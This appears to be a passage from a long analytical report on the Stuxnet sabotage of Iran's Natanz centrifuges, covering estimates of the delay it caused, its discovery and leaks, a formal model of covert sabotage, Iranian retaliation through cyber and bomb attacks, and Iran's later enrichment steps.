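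Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, quoted the institute's finding that Stuxnet had not delayed the buildup of uranium. Iran Times noticed that PressTV had left out the institute's sentence calling the attack's effect "significant." The two findings are compatible, because the worm could limit the size of the plant while Iran got more output from the machines that still worked.

Israeli officials also disagreed about how soon Iran could build a bomb. According to Albright and Stricker, Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Mossad, said in January 2011 that a series of malfunctions had delayed the program and that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. He later said that Iran could get one sooner in some scenarios. The new head of military intelligence said Iran could produce bombs within two years, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011).

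### What 1,000 idle machines cost

Iran Watch puts the capacity of an IR-1 at about 0.8 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them standing idle for six months would lose 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400 SWU. A first weapon might need about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which takes some 5,000 SWU to produce from natural uranium, at about 190 SWU per kilogram. The loss is therefore about 8 percent of the work for one weapon. In early 2010 the whole plant was performing roughly 3,400 SWU a year and could have made up the loss in six weeks.

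However, six months is too short for what happened at Natanz. If the number of machines changed steadily between the counts in the table, and June 2009 was the normal level, Iran had lost about 1,170 machine-years of operation by November 2010. At 0.8 SWU per machine-year, that is about 940 SWU, or a little over three months of the plant's output. This probably overstates the loss, since the idle machines seem to have been the worse ones.

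The table shows another slump, which began before the speed version of the worm existed. Output per machine fell from about 0.7 SWU a year in the fall of 2008 to little more than 0.5 in the first half of 2009. The earlier version, which attacked the valves, could have caused it, and Sanger's sources say the first attacks took place in 2008. But Iran was also starting up module A26, and new cascades tend to run badly at first. If sabotage caused the whole slump, Iran lost about another 600 SWU over a year. Adding that to the 940 brings the total loss to five or six months of output, less than a third of the separative work needed for one weapon.

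All this assumes that Iran was limited by enrichment work. If it was short of materials for new centrifuges, the loss of 1,000 machines mattered more. In February 2011 the institute estimated that Iran had the materials for 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s and had used up about 11,000, including the 1,000 it attributed to Stuxnet. That left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 without Stuxnet, so the worm used up between a fifth and a half of Iran's remaining reserve. At the ordinary rate of breakage, Iran would have needed 1,000 replacements in a little more than a year.

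By November 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. That was more than the institute had estimated Iran had the material to build, so either Iran had found more material or the estimate was too low. Any delay from the shortage was temporary, though Iran may have had to spend time and money getting around it.

The estimated delay is longer if the sabotage held back the plant's expansion. Between February and November 2009, Iran installed about 400 centrifuges a month. At that pace it would have had more than 15,000 at Natanz by the spring of 2011. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) reported that it had 15,420 by November 2013, about two and a half years later. That gap is an upper limit on the delay Stuxnet caused, and surely an overestimate. Sanctions were making special steel and other materials harder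 to buy. Iran was also feeding uranium into fewer than half of its centrifuges in November 2009, so installing more would not necessarily have produced more enriched uranium.

Loss of confidence could multiply the damage. Sanger's sources said that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole cascades to look for sabotage and removed machines that had seemed to work well. They distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Closing a cascade because ten of its machines had broken would reduce output by 131 SWU a year, compared with the 8 SWU lost from the broken machines alone.

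The counts already include those shutdowns, so they cannot be added to the 940 SWU. The counts leave out anything Iran decided not to build. An official at a Western intelligence agency told the institute that Iran would hesitate to build a secret plant now that outsiders knew so much about Natanz. If Iran put one off for that reason, the delay could have gained more time than all the broken centrifuges did. There is no way to confirm that from the inspectors' figures.

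### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

The time gained by the later attacks is harder to estimate. The July 2020 blast hit a plant that assembled advanced centrifuges, so it did not reduce the enrichment already under way. The delay depended on how soon Iran could assemble them elsewhere. The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* said it was unclear whether the setback would be significant.

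The April 2021 blackout hit centrifuges that were already operating. The roughly 6,000 IR-1s then at Natanz could perform about 4,800 SWU a year, at 0.8 SWU each, so stopping all of them for one month would reduce output by 400 SWU, as much as stopping 1,000 of them for six months. But if most of the 1,000 or so newer machines there were IR-2ms, which Iran Watch rates at 4 to 5 SWU each, they could do nearly as much work as all the IR-1s. The size of the loss therefore depends more on whether the newer machines escaped damage, as Iran said, than on exactly how many IR-1s broke.

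By 2021, Iran could replace IR-1 centrifuges far more easily than in 2010 because it had about 13,000 spares, which it had put into storage under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran Watch found that the 2021 sabotage did not appear to have reduced the total number of IR-1s by much. The loss of centrifuges was therefore unlikely to have delayed Iran for long, and most of the delay would have come from repairing the power supply and reinstalling and restarting the cascades.

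### What Natanz would have done otherwise

Module A24 is an uncertain comparison for A26 because nobody outside Iran knows whether Stuxnet attacked it. A24 had the same type of centrifuge, was in the same hall, and showed no widespread damage. It may have used frequency converters that Stuxnet did not target, in which case it gives some idea of how A26 would have run without sabotage. Or Stuxnet may have damaged A24 too, and Iran may have replaced the broken machines before the next inspection. Sanctions and Iran's own engineering problems were also slowing the plant, and their effects cannot be distinguished from those of sabotage in the quarterly totals.

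It is also unknown whether Iran would have used the lost time to make a bomb. Albright and Stricker wrote in 2011 that most international analysts thought it had not decided to build one. If they were right, sabotage was delaying Iran's ability to build a bomb, and breakout time is the better measure of the delay. The American estimate of breakout time was then about a year, with about 5,000 centrifuges enriching. Another 1,000 working equally well would have cut that to about ten months.

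## How the operation was discovered and what secrecy had been worth

Stuxnet could keep breaking centrifuges only while Iran's engineers did not know it was there. According to Zero Day, they remained unaware of it for about three years, from the fall of 2007 to the summer of 2010.

Two groups had noticed the worm's effects before then. On July 22, 2009, an engineer at Neda, an Iranian control-systems company that the worm had infected two weeks earlier, wrote on a Siemens forum that every computer at his firm was showing the same error in a Step 7 file. He suspected a virus because the error spread when he moved files by flash drive but not when he used a disc. He was almost certainly right, but according to Zetter his scans found nothing. Six months later, UN inspectors noticed how many centrifuges Natanz was replacing. *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet, the Most Menacing Malware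 in History* (Zetter, 2011) explains that they officially had no right to ask why, because their job was to track nuclear material.

### From crashing computers to a known weapon

In June 2010 a customer in Iran told VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, that its computers kept crashing and restarting. Sergey Ulasen, who worked on the case, told Kaspersky in the interview *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011) that he first suspected a conflict between programs. But the same fault was appearing on many of the customer's computers, including some with a fresh copy of Windows. After discussing the problem by phone with the company's Iranian partner, Ulasen connected remotely to an infected computer and found the worm.

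VirusBlokAda tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek, which owned one of the stolen certificates, but got no proper response. Ulasen then published his findings. The journalist Brian Krebs reported on them, and the researcher Frank Boldewin noticed that the worm searched for Siemens control software.

After that, outsiders analyzed the worm quickly. According to Symantec's timeline, VirusBlokAda reported it on June 17 and Microsoft issued a warning on July 16. On July 20 Symantec began monitoring traffic to the attackers' command servers, and by late September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. On August 6 Symantec reported that the worm could insert code into an industrial controller and hide it, which pointed to sabotage rather than theft. Over the following months Symantec and Langner matched the code to the cascades at Natanz.

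Iran seems to have learned much of this from the foreign researchers. A former member of its national computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no tests of its own in 2010 and was following his group's findings. But Iran probably acted quickly to block traffic to the command servers, which would explain why Symantec stopped seeing new infections there on August 22. Langner says the attackers could not monitor the worm or change it online after that.

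### The alleged Israeli change

In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta, his deputy Michael Morell, and General Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had to explain to Obama and Vice President Joe Biden why the worm had escaped. According to Sanger, they said an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while the computer was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer then left Natanz and went online, and the worm began copying itself around the world. "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis," one briefer said, adding that he didn't know whether the Americans had been part of it. Biden was angrier and said, "They went too far."

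The technical evidence does not fit this story well. Langner points out that an infected controller holds only the attack code, without the parts that infect Windows, so a laptop could not have caught the worm by being plugged into one. The worm spread over trusted networks and on USB sticks, not to random internet addresses, and Langner thinks contractors who worked at Natanz carried it to their other clients.

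Each copy of the worm that Symantec collected listed the computers it had passed through, and these lists led back to five organizations that the attackers had infected directly. If these were contractors, as Zetter's research indicates, the attackers released the worm outside Natanz, and it could have spread without escaping from the plant. Symantec's samples cover only part of the outbreak, however, so a separate leak from the plant is possible.

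If someone did make the worm more aggressive, the change was most likely in the March 2010 variant. That variant was the first to use a Windows flaw that let the worm run automatically from a USB drive, and it accounts for 69 percent of the infections Symantec traced. But an almost identical variant from April spread much less, and Symantec warns that its samples may be skewed. The published analysis does not show who made the change. Sanger also says it is unclear who introduced the error. Because the officials who described the meeting to him had an obvious reason to blame Israel, their claim is decent evidence that Americans suspected Israel but poor evidence that Israel was responsible.

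The president was authorizing the weapon step by step, yet his advisers apparently could not tell him who had last modified it. This is a general problem when two sponsors share a weapon, because either can change it but would bear only part of the harm if the change exposed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more aggressive version would bring extra delay worth 4 units to Israel and 2 to the United States, but would raise the chance of exposure by 20 percentage points. Exposure would do 10 units of harm to Israel and 30 to the United States, which depends more on computers and has more to fear from similar attacks. The added risk therefore amounts to an expected loss of 2 for Israel and 6 for the United States, so releasing the version would leave Israel 2 better off and the United States 4 worse off. Israel would release it if it could, although the two partners together would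 be 2 worse off.

Requiring both partners to approve every release would work only if each could check what the other was sending. Neither could take back a release once it had reached a controller, so when Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, the attackers could at most have stopped sending new versions.

Sanger's sources said they sent at least two more versions. No public sample confirms this, since the newest variant Symantec had collected by February 2011 dated from April 2010. But a version that never left the plant might not have been found.

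### The leaks and General Cartwright

The code contained only weak clues to who wrote it. One was the word "myrtus," which some readers connected to Queen Esther, whose Hebrew name means myrtle. The other was the number 19790509, which they took for the date on which Iran executed a Jewish businessman as an Israeli spy. Schneier found the date unconvincing because many other things happened that day. A careful author could also have planted both clues.

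Officials gave Sanger information that could not be learned from the code. After his article appeared on June 1, 2012, Republicans accused the White House of leaking secrets to help Obama win re-election, and the attorney general assigned prosecutors to investigate. They focused on Cartwright, who had helped propose the operation to Bush. On November 2, 2012, he told FBI agents that he had not discussed classified information with Sanger, but three days later he admitted that he had. By June 2013 American media were reporting that he was a target of the investigation, according to DW.

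The leak investigation then stalled. The Washington Post's *Leak investigation stalls amid fears of confirming U.S.-Israel operation* (2015) reported that a trial might force the government to confirm the operation, perhaps against Israel's wishes and during nuclear talks with Iran. The White House counsel had refused to provide documents that prosecutors wanted to use.

In October 2016 Cartwright pleaded guilty to lying to investigators (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*). Prosecutors asked for two years in prison (Maass, *Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist*, 2017). Obama pardoned him in January 2017, on the day the judge was due to sentence him (Engadget, *Obama pardons Stuxnet leak source*, 2017).

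In *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright*, Cartwright's lawyers, Craig, Sloan and Gants (2017), argued that he had been trying to protect secrets. Officials often meet reporters who already have a sensitive story and try to talk them out of publishing the most harmful details. Sanger supported this argument in a letter to the court, writing that he had already spoken to many sources in the United States, Israel and Europe, that the White House had advised him to approach Cartwright, and that the general's warnings had influenced what he left out.

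Prosecutors said Cartwright had disclosed classified information without authorization, some of it top secret. Both accounts could be true, since permission to meet a reporter might not have covered everything Cartwright told him. But if Sanger's letter is accurate, Cartwright was not the main source, and the secret had been leaking from several governments before he spoke.

The prosecution also came close to confirming Sanger's account. The government said classified information from Cartwright had appeared in a reporter's book, and his lawyers identified the reporter as Sanger. But the plea announcement did not mention Stuxnet, Iran or Israel. By charging Cartwright with lying, prosecutors avoided having to prove in open court that the operation had happened.

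### What each secret was worth

The sponsors were hiding three things: that someone was sabotaging the controllers at Natanz, how the sabotage worked, and who was behind it.

| Secret | When it came out | Main cost to the sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| That sabotage was happening | June to August 2010 | Loss of contact with infected computers, and a warned target |
| How it worked | August 2010 to 2013 | Loss of stolen certificates and Windows flaws; methods others could copy |
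| Who was behind it | Suspected from 2010; officials told Sanger by June 2012; still not formally acknowledged | A leak investigation, friction between the partners, and a precedent for other attackers |

In Langner's view, losing the first secret ended the operation. The immediate loss may have been modest, because Symantec thought the attackers had probably completed their initial attack by then, and Natanz was already recovering. But the sponsors lost the chance to attack again by the same route. Fast16 spread more selectively, and its purpose stayed hidden for two decades.

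Secrecy may not have added much delay. Langner credits Stuxnet with setting Iran back two years, which is at the high end of estimates, and thinks that openly destroying every working centrifuge would have set it back no further. If so, the costly effort to hide the attack confused Iran's engineers and reduced the risk of war, but did not delay the program any longer.

Revealing the method was damaging because others can reuse much of it. Microsoft patched the Windows flaws within months, but Siemens took two years to fix one weakness in its engineering software. Langner wrote that, as of 2013, no patch prevented an attacker from feeding a controller false sensor readings. Power stations and water plants in the United States use similar equipment. He argues that attackers would need a government's resources to rebuild Stuxnet, but not to carry out a cruder attack on many standard plants.

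Opinions differ most about how much harm came from naming the sponsors. Obama had worried that any American acknowledgment would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. Hayden told a Senate committee that publishing the story, true or not, was "almost taunting the Iranians to respond." Zenko (2012), in *National Security Leaks and Iranian Revenge*, called it ridiculous to think that a newspaper article would decide whether Iran attacked American infrastructure. Zenko has the better argument about Iran's motives. Security experts had been naming the United States and Israel for two years, and Iran hardly needed conclusive proof before retaliating, as it later did. Hayden's point is stronger if it concerns public pressure on Iran's leaders, who could ignore a suspicion more easily than a detailed front-page story.

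### Making a target doubt itself

Hidden sabotage can also make a government doubt its own abilities. "The intent was that the failures should make them feel they were stupid," one participant told Sanger. Sanger also reports that Iran fired people over the broken centrifuges.

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta 2025) turns this idea into a formal model. One state is working on a project, and another threatens sanctions unless the first stops. The project has a true chance of success, *b*, but its owner sees only a signal of it, such as test results. The signal equals *b* without sabotage and *b*/(1 + γ) with hidden sabotage, where γ measures how badly the attack distorts the results. To isolate this effect, the model assumes that the sabotage does no physical damage.

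The target quits if its estimated chance of success, multiplied by the project's value *V*, is less than the cost of sanctions, *S*. Suppose *S* is 30 percent of *V*, and γ is 1, so that sabotage makes the chance of success look like half its true value. If sabotage were impossible, the target would quit whenever its true chance of success was below 30 percent.

Suppose a project has a 50 percent chance of success, but sabotage makes its results suggest 25 percent. A target that is 90 percent sure nobody is interfering estimates the chance at 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 50 = 27.5 percent and gives up a project worth continuing. A target that thinks sabotage is as likely as not estimates 37.5 percent and carries on. The general thresholds are as follows.

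| Target's confidence that there is no sabotage | Quits under sabotage if its true chance is below | Quits without sabotage if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 32% | 16% |

Sabotage benefits the saboteur less as the target becomes suspicious. At 10 percent confidence, the saboteur is barely better off than if sabotage were impossible. But it cannot just stop, because a target that still blamed its bad results on sabotage would then quit only if its true chance of success was below 16 percent. The saboteur can end up carrying out attacks that leave it worse off than if it had never been able to sabotage the target. A state that is only suspected of sabotage also suffers, because its target blames real failures on sabotage.

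Vićić and colleagues hold the target's confidence fixed when bad results come in, which is a simplification because bad results are themselves a reason to suspect sabotage. If every true chance of success is equally likely beforehand, correcting for this lowers the thresholds under sabotage from 55, 40 and 32 percent to about 51, 36 and 31 percent. The effect is weaker but fades in the same way.

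The model is harder to apply to Iran. Vićić and colleagues suggest that self-doubt helped bring Iran into negotiations, since secret contacts with Washington were developing by late 2010. They also suggest that the talks had their own momentum by the time Iran understood the sabotage. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. But Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, so Iran's leaders had at least one good reason to think the program was succeeding.

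Iran already suspected sabotage before anyone discovered the worm. It had complained of manipulated equipment in 2007, and Sanger's sources said its engineers were shutting down cascades to look for sabotage before the discovery.

North Korea is a shaky comparison because experts disagree about whether the United States ever seriously tried to sabotage its missiles. After a series of failed tests, Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American interference. He also built apartment towers for his missile scientists and held rallies in their honor, and the program continued. The model predicts this behavior from a suspicious target, but a leader who wanted the missiles badly enough would have done the same.

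Zero Day reports that even after Stuxnet was discovered, Iranian engineers remained suspicious of their computers and equipment, and any glitch might make them think of sabotage. This seems to contradict the model, but the two effects can coexist. An engineer who blames a saboteur for a failure may think better of his own skills, which weakens the pressure to give up, and still lose days checking a working pump. So exposure may have ended most of the coercive value of hidden sabotage while leaving some of the delay.

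There is little direct evidence of how large that delay was. Vićić and colleagues cite Iran's quick accusations after the fire at Natanz in 2020 and the blackout in 2021 as signs of heightened suspicion. But those incidents were probably sabotage, so they don't show that Iran was wasting effort on false alarms.

### Two sponsors and an open secret

Adding a second government means more people can talk. If each government has an independent 10 percent chance of letting the secret out in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent. Olympic Games also involved the Dutch and, reportedly, other European services. Sanger had both American and Israeli sources. Partners can also compete for credit, and after Sanger's story came out, Israeli officials told reporters that the idea had been theirs.

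The partnership did give each side some cover. While the evidence pointed to "the United States or Israel," either could leave the other under suspicion, and the supposed clues in the code pointed only to Israel. The partnership later helped keep the operation officially secret, because Israel's possible objections were one reason not to put Cartwright on trial. By contrast, in the separate case of a CIA officer accused of leaking an older plan to sabotage Iran's program, the government disclosed sensitive details in court and let a Russian scientist who had taken part testify. Having two sponsors probably made the story more likely to come out, but made either government less likely to confirm it.

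That lack of confirmation may still be useful. Vićić and colleagues point to two works from 2018: Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, which discusses covert action as a way to limit escalation, and an article by Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich on "implausible deniability," in which a government denies what nearly everyone believes. The argument is that an open admission would humiliate the victim and pressure its leaders to retaliate. If the attacker says nothing, the victim can also say little, and both can avoid a fight neither wants.

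Iran's behavior in 2010 is consistent with this. It first denied that the worm had hit its enrichment plants, then said it had found and contained it. Iranian officials never responded to VirusBlokAda, and when Ulasen later met some of them in Minsk, they acted as if they knew nothing about it. Ulasen's Iranian friend asked never to be named. But Iran was generally secretive about Natanz and had reason to be embarrassed, so its silence does not prove that it was trying to avoid escalation.

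The American side is better documented. In 2015, nearly three years after the leaks, US officials still feared that confirming the operation could complicate the nuclear talks. Iran's negotiators presumably knew about it from press reports, but as long as Washington did not admit it, they did not have to demand an apology or explain why they were negotiating with a government that had sabotaged Iran's centrifuges.

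## How Iran retaliated and expanded its program

Washington did not admit to Stuxnet, which may have made it easier for Iran to negotiate but did not protect American companies. Between late 2011 and early 2014, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran knocked bank websites offline, wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company and broke into a Las Vegas casino group. Suspected Iranian agents also tried to bomb Israeli diplomats. Years later, Iran took two of its biggest nuclear steps within days of a killing and an explosion that it blamed on Israel.

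Timing alone is weak evidence that the sabotage caused Iran's actions, because Iran always had other grievances. Sanctions were tightening in 2012, the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran and Israel were striking each other openly by 2024.

### The attacks on American banks

A distributed denial-of-service attack floods a website with so much traffic that customers can't reach it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, which summarizes an indictment unsealed in March 2016, the attackers used thousands of infected computers to hit 46 companies, most of them financial, on more than 176 days. From September 2012 they attacked almost every week, between Tuesday and Thursday, during American business hours. On some days hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts, but the attackers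 took no customer data. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars defending their servers.

Prosecutors alleged that the seven men worked for two Iranian computer companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that one of them earned credit toward his compulsory military service. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*, Iran's foreign ministry objected that Washington had produced no documentary evidence.

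Prosecutors did not allege a motive. The best evidence of one is *Iran Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, a secret memo that the NSA wrote in April 2013 before a meeting with its British counterpart. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it. The memo says that intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector," and that senior Iranian officials knew about the attacks. The NSA did not expect to publish the memo, so it had no obvious reason to invent this.

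The phrase "Western activities" could, however, cover sanctions as well as sabotage. The choice of banks fits sanctions at least as well, because SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between the world's banks, had cut off Iranian banks in March 2012. In written testimony quoted in emptywheel's *Why Didn't the Government Make a Bigger Deal about Iranians Hacking* (2015), James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, described Iran's cyber program more generally as a tool for "asymmetric but proportional retaliation against political foes."

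Whether press leaks provoked Iran is disputed. Sanger's article on Olympic Games cannot have started the bank attacks, because prosecutors traced the first ones to December 2011, six months before it was published. But the attacks became far more frequent in September 2012, and the NSA dated the series only from August 2012. The article could therefore have contributed to the escalation, as could the European ban on Iranian oil that took full effect in July 2012.

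One defendant also gained access to the control system of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. He could read the water levels and would normally have been able to move the sluice gate, but it was disconnected for maintenance. Prosecutors did not explain why he accessed the system.

### Saudi Aramco and the Sands casino

On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon began erasing data at Saudi Aramco. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* reports that the malware wiped about 35,000 computers. According to Datamation, Aramco said that its network of 30,000 PCs was soon back online and that the attack had not affected oil production. Less than two weeks later, suspected state-sponsored hackers knocked the Qatari gas company RasGas offline.

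A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the Aramco attack as revenge for the Saudi monarchy's crimes. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)* reports that American officials blamed Iran without giving specific evidence, and that an insider with privileged access released the malware. The NSA memo also attributes the attack to Iran, without qualification, but does not explain how the agency reached that conclusion.

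In discussing the Aramco attack, the memo notes that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar cyberattack in April 2012 and that Iran had shown it could learn from others' actions, but it does not mention Stuxnet. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) interprets this as an admission that Western attacks had taught Iran to carry out its own. The inference is reasonable, but the memo does not say who attacked Iran's oil industry, and Iran could have learned a technique from an attack without seeking to avenge it.

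Another possible motive was oil revenue. Carr (2012), in *Was Iran Responsible for Saudi Aramco's Network Attack?*, relayed speculation from Saudi sources that Iran wanted to discourage the kingdom from pumping more oil to replace the Iranian oil that sanctions had taken off the market. Iran had warned the kingdom in January not to do so. The speculation is thinly sourced, but it would explain why the attackers chose Aramco, which had nothing to do with the worm. Iran may also have wanted revenge for the attack on its own oil industry and chosen Aramco as a similar target it could reach.

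The casino attack has the weakest connection to sabotage, because the hackers gave a different motive. In February 2014 they took down the websites of Las Vegas Sands for six days, crashed its email and stole employees' Social Security numbers. They also posted images condemning its chief executive, Sheldon Adelson, for comments about using nuclear weapons on Iran, according to WHYY's *Sands*. Bloomberg estimated the damage at some $40 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hackers launched massive cyber attack on Adelson's casino*, so one company may have lost about as much as all the banks together. Clapper (2015), in *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing*, attributed the attack to Iran and said that 2014 was the first year in which states had carried out destructive cyberattacks on American soil.

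### Plots against Israeli diplomats

On February 13, 2012, a motorcyclist attached a bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi and wounded the wife of Israel's defense representative in India. A second bomb, in Tbilisi, Georgia, failed to explode. The next day explosives went off by accident in a Bangkok house where several Iranians were staying. *Iranian Payback?* (Esposito 2012) reported, citing American sources, that the New Delhi attack was virtually identical to the attacks on Iran's scientists. A month before the New Delhi attack, a magnetic bomb had killed Ahmadi Roshan, who handled purchasing for Natanz.

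Iran denied involvement and blamed Israel. In 2013 a Thai court sentenced one Iranian to life in prison and another to 15 years, but prosecutors had not charged either man with terrorism or with trying to kill Israelis (Associated Press, *Thai court convicts 2 Iranians in bomb plot*, 2013). Indian police concluded that the Revolutionary Guard was behind the New Delhi bombing (The Forward, *Iran Behind New Delhi Blast*). An American official said only that the Qods Force, the Guard's branch for foreign operations, was "suspected of directing" attacks in Georgia, India, Thailand and Kenya in 2012 (U.S. Institute of Peace, 2013). Thai police had linked their case to New Delhi because the bombs looked the same, but Iran Times reported that Indian police had not yet received their laboratory results or spoken to the Thais.

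Most of the evidence for Iran's motive comes from Israelis. The Forward's *After Scientist Killings, Iran Aims To Strike Back* reports a closed lecture by Yoram Cohen, the head of Israel's internal security service, who said Iran wanted Israeli leaders to "think twice" before ordering another killing. In a study published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the Hezbollah specialist Matthew Levitt reports Israeli officials' view that the first killing, in January 2010, persuaded Iran to send the Qods Force to carry out attacks itself and to have Hezbollah prepare attacks on Israeli tourists. The officials thought Iran cared less about losing its scientists than about looking too weak to protect them.

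The same officials listed ruined centrifuges among Iran's reasons. Iran had not yet found Stuxnet in January 2010, so the officials could only have been referring to its older suspicion of doctored parts.

Indian police also found that the Guard first contacted a local journalist in February 2011 about attacking Israeli diplomats. If so, Roshan's death cannot have prompted the New Delhi plot, although the killing of Shahriari three months before the contact might have.

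Hezbollah had a separate motive, the killing of its military chief, Imad Mughniyeh, by a car bomb in Damascus in February 2008. It began trying to avenge him that May, well before the first of the four scientists was killed. In *Iran's Support for Terrorism in the Middle East*, Levitt (2012) told the Senate that Iran was retaliating for the sanctions and the killings of its scientists, while Hezbollah was avenging Mughniyeh. In July 2012 Hezbollah bombed a tour bus in Burgas, Bulgaria, killing five Israelis and the Bulgarian driver. The bombing was the deadliest of these attacks and is one of the hardest to attribute to the sabotage, because either motive would have been enough.

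### Who bore the cost

Most victims of the retaliation had no say in the sabotage. The floods of traffic harmed the banks' shareholders and customers, and the damage to Aramco's computers harmed Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia also feared an Iranian bomb and may have benefited from any delay, but no account of Olympic Games gives it a part in the decision. India, Georgia and Thailand were drawn into other countries' disputes. Some victims were diplomats and tourists from Israel, one of the likely sponsors of the sabotage.

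The earlier example, in which a campaign costs its two sponsors 12 units and brings them benefits worth 16, did not count harm to these outsiders. Suppose retaliation does another 5 units of harm, all of it to bystanders. The total cost is then 17, more than the campaign is worth, but the sponsors still gain 4 and will go ahead unless they have to compensate the bystanders or expect to suffer the retaliation themselves. A target that cannot easily hurt a strong state's government has good reason to look for more vulnerable victims, so some of the cost is likely to fall outside the partnership however the partners divide their own.

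How much of the harm to include in such a calculation depends on Iran's motive for each attack. Harm from the bank attacks probably belongs in part, and there is a fairly strong case that the attacks on diplomats were a response to the killings. The Aramco attack is doubtful, and the casino attack probably doesn't belong at all.

### Stuxnet in international law

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. In the *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a group of international lawyers invited by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged equipment. They disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an "armed attack," which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defense. Some thought it was, unless its sponsors could justify it as self-defense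 against a threat that had not yet materialized.

The manual is not binding, and no court has ruled on Stuxnet. But if the experts were right, the sponsors broke the law unless they had such a justification, even if no one could prove who they were.

A state that suffers an unlawful act can also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that are allowed if they are proportionate, stop short of force, and aim to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. The bank attacks come closest to this description, provided that the United States was responsible for Stuxnet and Iran wanted to stop the sabotage rather than punish it. Wiping Aramco's computers could not qualify as a countermeasure to the worm because Saudi Arabia had not released it, and bombing diplomats could not qualify because it is a use of force. Iran never argued that any of these attacks were countermeasures,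 because that would have meant admitting to them.

### What Iran's hackers can do now

In 2012 Iran's hackers mostly flooded websites with traffic and erased disks, but by late 2026 some were reprogramming industrial controllers. YAC News' *Iran-linked hackers target U.S. water and UK energy infrastructure* (2026) describes a November report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on CyberAv3ngers, a group that American agencies attribute to the Revolutionary Guard. The group altered controller logic and changed the readings on operators' screens at American water utilities and British energy companies. At one American site it also disabled alarms and shutdown functions. The report documents no physical damage.

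Like Stuxnet, the attackers kept operators from seeing what was happening while they changed the process, but they got in much more easily because the victims had left their controllers reachable from the internet. Siemens, which worked on the report, found no new flaws in its products. Langner had warned in 2013 of cruder attacks like these.

In October and November, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems in eight European countries, forcing shops to throw food away. One Swedish supermarket found its freezer controls set to 50 degrees Celsius. France's blood service moved frozen plasma to offline storage. French officials suspect Iran but have not confirmed its involvement, according to *French Supermarkets Faced Repeated Cyberattacks* (International Business Times, 2026). *Iran's hackers are building out an AI arsenal* (Sabin, 2026) also reports suspected attacks on American water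 plants and on freezers at military commissaries, and an investigation into as many as 50 commercial ships. Researchers found signs that CyberAv3ngers was building AI models into its operations, though nobody has shown that AI was used in the refrigeration attacks.

None of this is good evidence of revenge for Stuxnet. Iran has been at war with the United States since February 2026, and the security specialists Sabin interviewed see the war as the main reason for the attacks.

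### Enrichment after the killing and the explosion

Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 deal before the explosions of 2020. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. Iran passed both limits in July 2019, 14 months after the American withdrawal. By early November 2020 the IAEA put Iran's stock at about 12 times the limit. In mid-November, before Fakhrizadeh died on the 27th, Iran started enriching with IR-2m centrifuges in the underground halls at Natanz.

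Four days after Fakhrizadeh's killing, parliament passed a law requiring Iran to resume enriching to 20 percent, produce at least 120 kilograms of that material a year, and install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges. The law also required the government to end the IAEA's extra inspection rights within about two months unless the other parties lifted oil and banking sanctions. The killing clearly helped the law pass, since President Hassan Rouhani's government opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. But legislators had already been working on the bill, and both its title and its deadline concerned sanctions. The killing more plausibly made the law pass sooner and in a tougher form than gave Iran the idea for it.

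The main steps, from IAEA reports and Iranian announcements, followed a variety of events:

| Date | Step | Preceding event |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the deal's limits | American withdrawal and renewed sanctions |
| January 4, 2021 | Enriches to 20% at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | The December law |
| February 23, 2021 | Ends the extra inspection rights | The law's deadline, with sanctions still in force |
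| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% at Natanz | The explosion of April 11 |
| June 2022 | Removes 27 IAEA cameras | Criticism by the IAEA's board |
| November 2022 | Enriches to 60% at Fordow | A second board resolution |
| December 2024 | Greatly increases 60% output at Fordow | Another board resolution, and exchanges of strikes with Israel |

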